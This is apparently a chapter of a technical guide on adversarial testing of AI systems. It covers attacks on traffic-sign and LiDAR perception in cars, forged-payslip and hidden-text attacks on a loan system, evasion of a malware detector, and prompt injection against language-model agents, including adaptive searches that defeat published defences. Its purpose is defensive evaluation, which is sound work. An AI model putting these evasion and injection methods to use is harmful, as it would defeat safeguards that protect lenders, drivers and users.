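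SysAdv requires full knowledge of the detector, which an attacker may not have. But older attacks also caused violations when the team made the car brake more gently. At 35 mph, with braking of 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. The car then needs about 36 m to stop instead of 20 m. At 36 m, YOLO v5 recognises even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames, so the patch may not be responsible for all of these violations. The results also depend on the object being hidden. An older attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign, and SysAdv raised this to 82%.

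### Cars on the market

Few researchers had tested whole cars before this. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in self-driving cars. Only 25.4% of the evaluations tested the driving system, and the share was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most studied component. Earlier surveys had found system tests in all attack studies on drones and in 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on complete driving systems, still describes most earlier work as testing modules in isolation.

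Simulations also don't show whether these attacks work on cars that people can buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the same three attacks on four recent models from leading brands. The researchers didn't know the cars' networks, so they developed the patches on two publicly available ones and hoped that the patches would also fool the cars. One car recognises both stop signs and speed limits and the others recognise only one of the two, which made 30 combinations of attack, public network and car function. In 28 of them, the attack failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks reported an average of 51.6% on networks that the patches weren't developed on.

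The other two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three runs. One of them used RP2, whose published success rate on unfamiliar networks was 18.9%. So the component figure was far too high for most of the cars and far too low for one.

Wang and colleagues found a likely contributing cause by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. These cars store a detected sign until they have passed its position, so an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach to hide a real sign, but only once to make the car recognise a fake one. Suppose a patch fails completely in the first half of the approach and works perfectly in the second. Its average success rate is 50% whether it is meant to hide a sign or fake one, but on these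 cars the hiding attack would always fail and the faking attack would always succeed.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car fooled by two attacks has it. The unfamiliar networks probably matter too, and the test speed of 5 mph may too, since it gives a camera many more chances to detect a sign than it would get in normal traffic.

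The prediction that fake signs are easier has held up so far. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people and like traffic signs to a detector. The patterns had a 97% success rate against the sign-recognition systems of two production car brands. In a simulation of the full driving system, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the earlier attacks never did. Some production cars are therefore vulnerable to printed patterns, although the hiding experiments might have suggested otherwise.

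### Parts that pass alone and fail together

In the examples so far, at least one component failed its own test. A system can also fail when every part meets its specification. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey, covers 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and robots, and traces how an error moves from one module to the next. In one example, an attacker fires a laser at a car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to create a "ghost" vehicle that isn't really there. The ghost must seem very close to make the car brake hard, and with modern sensors attackers have great difficulty producing one within 5 m. Someone testing only the sensor and detector might reasonably conclude that the danger is small.

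But a moving ghost at medium range is feasible. The attack doesn't work in every frame, so the ghost may flicker, but the tracker fills the gaps, as it should for a real vehicle that briefly disappears from view. The same function protected the car in the stop-sign experiments, but here it helps the attacker. The prediction module predicts that the ghost will soon cross the car's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid a collision. All three components have worked correctly on the data they received.

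Zhang and colleagues identify 12 such routes between modules that earlier work had overlooked. Two experts drew the graphs for each attack by hand and reconciled their versions, so the graphs show which routes are possible but give no success rates. The team tested only some of the routes in experiments. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) measures a related effect in cars that share sensor data. An attacker falsifies position data so that a vehicle in the next lane appears to be in the victim's lane. In a simulator, the victim braked on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost about half its speed within a second.

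The loan system could fail in the same way. Suppose the language model lists an applicant's existing loan repayments, one entry per loan, and the program for the 40% rule reads only the first entry. The applicant who earns €2,400 a month repays €750 a month on two loans, €150 on one and €600 on the other. If she uploads the statement for the smaller loan first, the program adds €150 to the new repayment of €310, compares the total of €460 with the limit of €960, and passes her application. The language model would still pass a test of the figures it extracts, and the program would pass a test that gives it one repayment figure at a time. She has hidden no text and changed no fact, and only a test that runs from the upload page to the decision would reveal the problem.

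Driving has a further complication, because each action of the car changes what its camera records next, which testers call a *closed loop*. Errors can build up or cancel out in this loop, but a test on recorded video leaves it out. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason in words, found that successful attacks added three or four collisions, while other types of incident didn't all increase. A car that an attack has pushed off course may avoid one kind of accident by having another, so a tester who counts only one kind of incident could record an attack as an improvement.

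### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

A system's failure rate can be wrong if it is calculated from those of its parts, but a supplier may calculate it that way because system tests are expensive. Suppose the lender adds two filters. One searches uploaded documents for hidden text, and the other compares the extracted income with the salary payments on the bank statements. In separate tests, each misses 10% of attacked applications. If an attack has to get past both, the supplier might multiply the rates and promise that only 1% of attacked applications will get through.

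The chance of getting past both filters equals the chance of getting past the first, multiplied by the chance of getting past the second *given that the attack got past the first*. The second factor is 10% only if the failures are independent. Suppose both filters use the same program to extract text from the files, and the 10% that each misses are the files that confuse this program. Then every attack that passes the first filter also passes the second, and the joint miss rate is 10%. Separate tests can't rule this out, because two miss rates of 10% are compatible with any joint rate from 0% to 10%. The tester has to run the same attacked applications through both filters and count those that pass both.

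The calculation for the tracker also assumes independence, in this case between frames, as does the simulation by Wang and colleagues, which deletes each detection at random. Real frames a twentieth of a second apart look almost the same, so misses probably come in clusters. In the extreme case, the detector would miss every frame in 12.7% of approaches and none in the others, so the tracker would fail in 12.7% of approaches instead of 5%.

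For cars with a memory, Wang and colleagues propose measures that also multiply success rates over successive parts of the approach. With five parts and a 50% success rate in each, their formulas give 3.1% for hiding a sign (0.5^5) and 96.9% for faking one (1 − 0.5^5). If the patch instead works throughout on sunny days and never on cloudy ones, and half the days are sunny, both rates are 50%. When successes cluster in this way, hiding a sign is easier than calculated and faking one is harder.

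An attacker who targets all the filters at once is a worse problem, because the filters then offer little protection even if they are independent for random attacks. Suppose 1% of randomly generated attacks get past both of the lender's filters. An attacker with copies of the filters can test files privately, as with a copy of the language model, and submit only those that pass both. If the filters always treat the same file the same way, these files will get past the lender's filters every time, and the 1% indicates only how long the search takes.

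Defences for self-driving cars often rely on a similar assumption. One common method checks a sensor's result against another source, which Shen and colleagues note should ideally be independent. Of the eight defence papers in their survey, only three tried an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. In one of the three, the researchers attacked the camera and the LiDAR simultaneously, and comparing their outputs still detected the attack. Sensors that work on different physical principles may be harder to fool together than two filters that read the same text, but the combination has to be tested to establish this.

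### What component tests are still good for

Component tests are much cheaper than system tests. Shen and colleagues estimate that a self-driving test vehicle costs about $250,000, not including a track and safety precautions. Simulation costs far less, but it takes considerable engineering work and leaves some doubt about whether the results hold for real cars. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign results as a reason to test on real hardware as well. For the loan system, a tester can run thousands of altered payslips through the language model overnight, whereas the system test requires an attack team and the loan officers' time. It makes sense to use component tests to find promising attacks and system tests to see which of them affect the whole system.

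Component tests also help diagnose failures. If a system test ends with a car past the stop line, testers can't tell from that result alone whether the detector, the tracker or the brakes were at fault. Wang and colleagues could explain why the old attacks failed, and build one that succeeded, only because they had measured the detector separately at each distance.

A component failure that does no harm today can also be an early warning. The FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations at 35 mph until the team reduced the braking force, a change unrelated to the detector. A tester who had recorded the detector's weakness would know to repeat the system test after such a change. Even if the lender's officers currently catch every misread income, the language model's error rate shows the risk of letting the system approve small loans without an officer.

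Component tests are more informative when the tester counts only failures that could affect the outcome. Between the start of detection and the braking distance, the original stop-sign attacks succeeded in 27% to 34% of frames and the full SysAdv versions in 57% to 85%, a much clearer difference than in the averages over all distances. For the loan system, the tester would count only misreadings that move an application across the 40% limit. Reading the applicant's €2,400 as €2,500 wouldn't count, because the rule would still refuse her.

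## Attacking perception and detection systems

Some AI systems take in an image, a signal, a file or a record of a transaction and assign it to a category, such as "permit holder" or "malware". Testing such a system against an attacker takes six steps:

1. Measure how the whole system performs without an attack.
2. Fix the entry point.
3. Attack the model alone, because trials are cheap there.
4. Pass the successful inputs through the whole system.
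5. Design new attacks that take account of every component on the way.
6. Judge the final effect.

The loan system's robustness requirement left out falsified payslips, because they deceive people as well as machines. Suppose the lender now adds a *forgery detector*, a neural network that classifies a picture of each payslip as genuine or forged. The upload page shrinks and compresses the picture before it reaches the detector. An applicant who earns €2,400 edits her payslip to show €3,400, then adjusts the picture's pixels so that the detector classifies it as genuine. The attack succeeds if the lender approves the loan.

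### Baseline and entry point

Suppose the lender refuses 90 of 100 forged applications without an attack and 60 of the same 100 with one. Ten of the 40 it now approves would have been approved anyway, so the attack turned 30 of 90 refusals into approvals, a success rate of one in three. The tester also needs genuine payslips to measure how many honest applicants the detector rejects.

A hundred cases give only a rough baseline. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues calculate that 601 cases are enough to estimate a rate to within four percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is. By the same formula, 100 cases give a margin of error of up to ten points.

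What an attacker controls depends on where they enter the system. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an image classifier as a chain of sensor, preprocessing and network, and treats an attacker who reaches the preprocessing input as more realistic than one who reaches the network directly. The loan applicant controls a file, while a driver at the car-park gate controls only a plate in front of a camera. Even a file limits the attacker, because common image formats store brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attack that relies on fractional changes in brightness may stop working when the attacker saves the image.

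### Four ways to find an attack

A model's *loss* measures how far its output is from the correct answer. The *gradient* of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) uses this information repeatedly:

> *x*(*k* + 1) = Π[*x*(*k*) + α · sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*(*k*)), *y*))]

Here *x*(*k*) is the picture after *k* steps, *f* is the model, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel moves by the same amount, α. If a pixel ends up further than a limit ε from its original value, Π moves it back to the limit. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four steps upwards, and Π keeps it there after a fifth. Despite its name, the attack uses gradient ascent to search for the picture with the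 highest loss within the limit.

Testing with only a single-step attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, attacked three networks that classify traffic signs. A single-step gradient attack lowered the best network's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.3%, while ten steps of PGD with the same perturbation limit lowered it to 55.5%.

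PGD requires access to the model's parameters, called *white-box* access. An attacker without it has *black-box* access and can develop the attack on a substitute model, as the researchers did for the production cars. For this *transfer attack*, the attacker only has to be able to submit the input to the target. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the target is robust, because the substitute may have been a poor match.

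A *query-based attack* searches for an input that fools the target by submitting many inputs and comparing the outputs. Some versions need the model's confidence scores, which few deployed systems reveal. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final decision. It starts from a heavily altered picture that the model already misclassifies, then reduces the alteration step by step while keeping the wrong label. This often takes thousands of queries, and at the car park each one means driving up to the barrier again.

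An attacker who alters a physical object can't control the exact picture, because distance, angle, light and printing all change it. *Expectation over transformation* therefore searches for the alteration with the highest average loss over many random versions of the scene. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can generate, say, 30 versions of a taped number plate, average their gradients and take one PGD step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the same method against defences that alter inputs at random.

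| Method | Access it needs | Why it may fail on a vulnerable system |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Parameters of the model | The gradient is missing or misleading |
| Transfer attack | A substitute model and one submission to the target | The substitute differs too much from the target |
| Query-based attack | Many answers from the target, as scores or decisions | The attacker has too few queries, or wastes them on changes that preprocessing removes |
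| Expectation over transformation | Usually gradients, plus a realistic range of scenes | The range leaves out the conditions at the real site |

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack makes any model look robust, so testers benefit from a standard attack. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change needed to cause an error, and a query-based search that uses the model's scores. The model fails on an input if any of the four succeeds. Testers don't have to tune anything, which removes one common source of overestimated robustness. Croce and other researchers soon set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a fixed limit on how much the attack can change each image.

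Researchers still use RobustBench as a reference for models tested in isolation. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio et al., 2026) cites it for the rule that only one of several attacks needs to succeed, and as an example of research that evaluates isolated components.

RobustBench results don't carry over to complete systems because of what the benchmark leaves out. It excludes models that behave randomly, have mostly zero gradients or run an optimisation loop before they answer, because AutoAttack is less reliable on them. Deployed systems often contain steps with these properties outside the model. The supplier of the forgery detector can still reasonably report an AutoAttack score for the network. A low score is a warning, but a high score is evidence of robustness only to small changes in images fed directly into the network.

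### What preprocessing does to an attack

Most systems crop, shrink or compress a picture before it reaches the model. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measures how this affects query-based attacks on an image classifier. It rates attacks by the size of the change the attacker has to make, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A smaller figure means a stronger attack. The table gives averages for one method, HopSkipJump, where any wrong label counts as a success.

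| Preprocessing | Attack that ignores it | Attack that takes account of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

In the most extreme case that Sitawarin and colleagues cite, the size of the change grew from 3.7 to 28.5, more than sevenfold. The reason is easiest to see with shrinking. A program that shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping some pixels and discarding the others keeps about one in 21. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes most of the effort on discarded pixels. Knowing it, the attacker can instead work on the small picture, then calculate the smallest change to the large one that shrinks to the same result.

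Model-only attacks can therefore succeed less often against the whole system, making it look more robust than it would be against an informed attacker. With JPEG compression, the informed attack needed a smaller change than it did against the bare model (1.5 instead of 3.6). Compression may help the attacker because a tiny change can push a value across a rounding threshold.

Some preprocessing does protect the model. Against neural compression, the informed attack still needed a change over four times as large as on the bare model. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested a sequence of shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression against QEBA, another query-based attack, with the goal of producing a particular wrong label. The required change was 283 for the uninformed attack and 154 for the informed one, compared with 19 on the bare model. The lender can find out how much of the protection is real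 only by testing with the informed attack.

Attackers can often discover a system's preprocessing by querying it. In Sitawarin and colleagues' procedure, the attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two pictures that differ by the smallest possible step in one pixel but receive different labels. Nearly any further change to the pictures is likely to give both the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step, such as shrinking to 224 pixels, and alters both pictures in a way the guessed step would exactly cancel. If neither label changes, the guess is probably right.

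On publicly hosted models, this took an average of 52 queries for cropping, 70 for JPEG compression, 49 for common shrinking settings and 632 for arbitrary ones. The attack that follows uses far more queries, and its results keep improving up to about 10,000. All these numbers exceed the ten submissions that the lender allows per application, so the attacker would have to spread the queries over many applications or practise on a copy. A determined attacker might do so, and the tester should therefore assume that such an attacker knows the preprocessing.

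Attackers can also target preprocessing. They can construct a large image that turns into a different one when a program shrinks it, and developers have added defences against this. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an attack on the scaling program and the model together that most of these defences failed to stop.

### Defences that hide the gradient

A gradient attack also fails when the gradient is useless, even if the model is as vulnerable as before. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. Rounding and similar steps leave no gradient to follow. Randomness makes the gradient from a single run misleading. A very long chain of computations can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode.

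Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent robustness to hidden gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially, while keeping changes to the inputs within the limits each paper had set. Four of the seven, when used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy under attack. One of the two defences without hidden gradients trained the network on adversarial inputs and kept 47% accuracy.

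The main workaround for rounding is to run the real system forwards, including the rounding, but calculate the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to an input that fools the system. The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over several runs, and long computations by rewriting the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

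Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds successful inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

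The easiest check to run on the forgery detector is the one that doesn't limit how much the attacker can change the image. The attacker could then replace the forged payslip with a picture of a genuine one, so the attack should succeed. If the tester's program still can't fool the detector, the program is at fault and its other results are weak evidence about the detector.

A test can be unreliable even when none of the five warning signs appears, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. Under ten steps of PGD, an image classifier kept 60.6% accuracy with the noise and 50.9% without it. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, about six percentage points below the classifier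 without noise. They recommend adding the averaged attack to the checks, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

A system tester will encounter hidden gradients even where nobody designed a defence. The lender's upload page rounds pixel values when it compresses a picture, and the 40% rule gives the same answer for nearly all small changes in income. An automatic gradient attack on the whole loan system would probably stall at these points, and the tester could mistake the attack's failure for robustness.

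### Attacking all the parts at once

An adaptive attack on the forgery detector must make the detector classify the payslip as genuine while the language model still reads the income as €3,400 and the officer notices nothing odd. Pixel changes that fool the detector may also blur the digits, and the application would then fail anyway. To attack both models at once, the tester can replace the compression step with an approximation that has a usable gradient, then run PGD on the sum of the two models' losses. The officer's judgement has no gradient, so the tester has to limit visible changes and then try the results on real officers.

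The traffic-sign experiment shows that attacking a system's parts separately can underestimate the robustness of the whole. Gao and colleagues combined three networks by adding up the probabilities each one gave to every sign, with more weight for the safer networks. Under PGD, the combined system was 62.2% accurate, compared with 46.9% to 56.8% for the individual networks. When they raised the limit on the change from 0.03 to 0.05, each network lost another four to six percentage points, but the combined system's accuracy stayed at 62.2%.

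One of the five signs is that a larger limit brings no more success. The reason may be that none of the attack settings Gao and colleagues list targets the vote itself. Such an attack would be easy to build, because a weighted sum of probabilities has a gradient whenever the networks do. Until someone tries it, the 62.2% is best read as an upper bound on the vote's robustness to changes of this size.

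Some protections exist only at the system level. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes that a system keep a history of queries and look for sequences that resemble a search for an adversarial input. It also introduces "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade this kind of defence. The lender's tester should leave submission limits and any monitoring switched on, and count an attack as stopped if they block it before it succeeds.

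### Where to run the final test

The tester can observe whether a forged payslip leads to an approved loan by using a complete copy of the loan system with real officers. At the gate, the final effect is a raised barrier, and the tester has to decide how much of the real equipment to use. A simulation replaces the whole scene with software. A *hardware-in-the-loop* test runs real devices on artificial input. For example, the real camera could be connected to the real controller and face a screen that shows approaching cars. A physical test uses a real car, a real plate and the real gate.

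| | Simulation | Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | Lowest once the model of the scene exists | Low to moderate, plus equipment | Highest: people, site and safety measures |
| Realism | Depends on how well the software reproduces light, lenses and timing | Real processing and timing, artificial scene | Real in every respect, but only for the conditions on the day |
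| Repeatability | Exact, if the tester fixes the random numbers | High, with small variations in the devices | Low, because light, weather and driving vary |
| Best use | Searching for attacks, and rare or dangerous cases | Checking that attacks survive the real devices | Confirming the result on a sample |

A sensible order is to search for attacks in simulation, feed the best ones to the real devices, and then confirm them physically. At five minutes per approach, 299 physical trials at the gate would take about 25 hours, which is feasible. The same number with a test car on a closed track would cost far more, so teams combine environments, as the stop-sign researchers did when they filmed real signs and simulated the drive.

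Each test environment can give misleading results. A screen in front of a camera can add flicker and reflections that no real plate has, so an attack may fail on the screen but work outdoors. An attack found in simulation may work only because of a quirk in the simulated light. The tester should first run some cases without an attack in all the environments and compare the results. If the simulated gate misreads 1% of ordinary plates and the real one misreads 6%, the simulation leaves out something important.

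Testers have a similar choice with systems that process files or transactions. They can replay the files or transactions through a copy of the software, run them on a full copy of the production equipment, or use marked test accounts in the live system. The copy must have the same versions, thresholds and time limits as the live system, because a difference in any of these can change whether an attack succeeds.

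### A malware detector with three stages

The September 2026 study by Ponte and colleagues applies much of this procedure to a malware detector. Commercial antivirus makers keep their designs secret, so the team built an open detector, OBELISK, with the structure that commercial products are thought to use. In the first stage, OBELISK compares a file with *signatures*, which are patterns from known malware, and with a list of known harmless files. In the second, *static* stage, a model estimates from the file's contents how likely it is to be malicious. In the third, *dynamic* stage, an emulator runs the program in isolation and another model classifies its behaviour.

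Checking signatures takes hundredths of a second per file and the static model takes fractions of a second, but emulation takes about eight seconds. In the standard version, every file that the first two stages neither recognise nor flag goes on to emulation, including nearly all harmless files, so the average is at least four seconds per file. The faster versions let the static model clear a file as harmless if its estimated probability of malware is below a threshold. The team compared 37 configurations, made up of the standard version and three faster designs at twelve thresholds each.

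In all four threat models, the attacker tries to get a malicious file past the detector without changing what the program does, but what the attacker knows varies from one to the next. The team used published research tools to alter 700 malware samples, 100 from each of seven families. They set every configuration to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless files and counted an attack as successful if any variant of a sample got past the whole system.

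| Threat model | What the attacker knows | Attacks stopped by signatures, standard version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the system; practises on a substitute model | About 75% |
| 2 | The signatures | About 25% |
| 3 | The static model | About 75% |
| 4 | The signatures and the static model | About 25% |

Signatures stop only a third as many attacks when the attacker knows them, so a tester who assumes they are secret will overestimate their protection threefold if they leak. Ponte and colleagues consider such a leak realistic because antivirus products often store signatures on the user's own computer. Knowledge of the static model, the more sophisticated component, doesn't change the share of attacks that signatures stop.

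For the system as a whole, the slow standard version was the most robust under almost every threat model. The versions with models trained only on files left over from earlier stages were the least robust. At their best threshold, their average detection rate for attacked malware was up to ten percentage points lower than the standard version's.

The version that is fastest to train belongs to the same group. It detects about 96% of ordinary malware, so a test without an attacker would make the shorter training time seem worthwhile. Under attack, its dynamic stage stopped almost nothing that had got past the first two stages. That stage's training set had 3,373 behaviour reports, compared with 67,611 for the full version. The fast version's high threshold also makes evasion easier, because a file that the static model clears never reaches emulation.

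These results probably overstate the robustness of every version. The team attacked only the first two stages or substitutes for them, then passed the files through the whole system. They did not run a search against the final verdict because each query might have had to wait for the emulator. At about eight seconds per query, with up to 500 queries for each of the 700 samples, one attack on one configuration could take about 33 days. Ponte and colleagues point out that an attacker who ran such a search would do at least as well as they did.

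The evaluation also left out files that the system failed to process. This keeps the comparison between versions clean, but how a deployed detector handles such files affects its security. A full system test would include them and count a malicious file as missed if the detector labels it harmless by default.

The attacks also slowed the detector down, even when it eventually caught the altered files, and accuracy figures don't measure this delay. Altered files take longer to analyse, and those that pass the first two stages trigger emulation. The delay matters most when the static stage runs on the user's computer and the dynamic stage runs on a remote server. If the computer lets the program start before the correct verdict arrives, the malware may already have done its damage. Ponte and colleagues scored the verdict, so a tester who wants to judge the final effect would also have to record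 what the program had done by then.

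## Attacking language-model applications and agents

Unlike the malware detector, which returns a verdict, applications built on language models return free text, and some also take actions. In an *agent*, the model chooses a tool, such as a program that sends email, and uses the result to choose the next step. Gradients are less useful for attacking these systems because text consists of discrete units, and a small change in wording can change the output unpredictably. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text, including attacks that people write by hand.

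### The application as the unit of test

The language model in the loan system only reads documents. As an example of an agent to test, suppose the lender also adds an assistant for its loan officers. The assistant answers questions about an application, opens customer records, emails applicants about missing documents and keeps notes for later cases.

The model is only one part of this assistant. The lender writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A search program chooses which documents the model receives, permissions limit which records the tools can open, a filter screens incoming text, and a memory carries notes from one case to the next.

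Any of these parts can change the outcome of an attack. If the email tool accepts only the address on the application form, an injected order to send data to a stranger fails even if the model follows it. Memory can make an attack worse. A sentence from one applicant's contract may end up in the notes and alter another applicant's case a week later, which a test that stops when the conversation ends would miss. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of parts tested, so the tester should record the version of each part, including the system prompt, which the lender can change quickly.

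*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for focusing on flaws in individual models and overlooking how models, users and environments interact. This criticism applies to most published figures, because they come from models that researchers placed in simulated agents.

### Misuse by the user and injection by others

In direct misuse, the user attacks the application by trying to make it do something its operator forbids. The user is often the victim of indirect prompt injection, although an applicant who hides text in her own payslip is the attacker.

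Anyone who transfers one euro to a loan applicant's account can write the payment reference, which then appears on the bank statement she uploads. A hostile acquaintance could use that text to try to get her application refused. If the lender responded to repeated misuse by blocking the user, it would punish the victim.

Direct and indirect attacks need separate results because their success rates can differ widely. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report on a public competition in which direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. For attacks that aimed at a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this isn't a controlled comparison. In OpenAI's own tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones,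 according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A single average could make such a system look safe if most of the test cases were direct.

### Channels and forbidden effects

The tester starts by listing every channel through which text from outside can reach the model, and who can write to it. Each channel then needs at least one forbidden effect that someone can observe. "The assistant must not be manipulated" is impossible to check, whereas "no email goes to an address that isn't on the application form" takes one look at the mail log. For the lender, the list might begin like this:

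| Channel | Who can write to it | A forbidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded documents | The applicant, and anyone whose text appears in them | Approval of an application that the rules refuse on the true documents |
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | A reply that contains another customer's data |
| Customer records | Staff, and past applicants through free-text fields | A change to a record that no officer requested |
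| Notes from earlier cases | The assistant, from any text it has processed | A different result in an unrelated case |
| The officer's questions | The officer | Access to a record outside the officer's own cases |

Only the last row concerns direct misuse. The notes are easy to overlook because the lender's own system writes them, but their content can come from a stranger. File names and error messages from tools belong on the list for the same reason.

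Test results from one channel may not reliably predict results from another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers on the same tasks across two attack surfaces to see whether comparisons between the models stay stable. A lender should attack each channel separately until it has compared the channels in its own system.

In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for a red-teaming specification, TS 42119-7. Its scope is "technology-agnostic guidance" on identifying risks, objectives and attack vectors, and on planning and carrying out red-team exercises in line with the general software-testing standards. Guidance this general can require a team to list an application's channels, but it is unlikely to mention specific ones such as payment references, so the list will still depend on people who know the application.

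### AgentDojo and the state of the environment

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) established much of the method for measuring these effects. The benchmark has four simulated environments: an office suite, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for example in an email. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases from 97 user tasks.

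After the agent finishes, ordinary program code inspects the environment to determine whether the attack succeeded. For example, if the attacker's account holds more money, the attack worked, regardless of what the agent wrote to the user. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that redirects the agent might also redirect the judge.

They report three measures. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Only utility under attack shows whether an attacker can disable the agent at will, for example because the agent stops working whenever it reads a suspicious sentence.

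A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is too weak to carry out the attack. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. One attack in AgentDojo's travel environment required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It succeeded in 0% of cases, often because the agent completed only one of the two tasks. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. If the agent can't do it even then, the failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

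The most effective defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried in 2024 was to restrict the agent's tools. Before reading any outside text, the agent selected the tools it needed for the user's task and lost access to the rest, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. This can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as in 17% of the test cases. Even stricter isolation can fail when the injection only changes a result that the agent returns. They give the example of a hotel listing containing text that makes the agent recommend the hotel. Text in a payslip can similarly make the lender's document reader report a false income, so restricting tools would protect the lender's assistant but do little for the document reader.

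### Fixed attacks, automated search and human red teams

The attacks supplied with AgentDojo are fixed texts, and its makers warned that a defence can stop any particular text without being robust. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

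The automated search repeats four steps. A language model proposes several attack texts, the tester runs them against the defended system, a second model scores how close each came to the goal, and the best ones go back to the first model to build on. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 800 queries per case. *Spotlighting* uses special markers to separate instructions from data. Protect AI and PIGuard are filters that classify incoming text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear, since outside text must then have caused them.

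| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

A tester who used only the fixed attack would have concluded that PIGuard and MELON were completely effective. PIGuard resisted the search better than the others, but it prevented the agent from doing nearly half of its useful work. A filter tuned to raise fewer false alarms might be less resistant.

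The fixed attack was even less informative against another model, GPT-5 Mini. It failed every time, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A supplier using the fixed attack could have added any filter to that model and reported an attack success rate of 0%.

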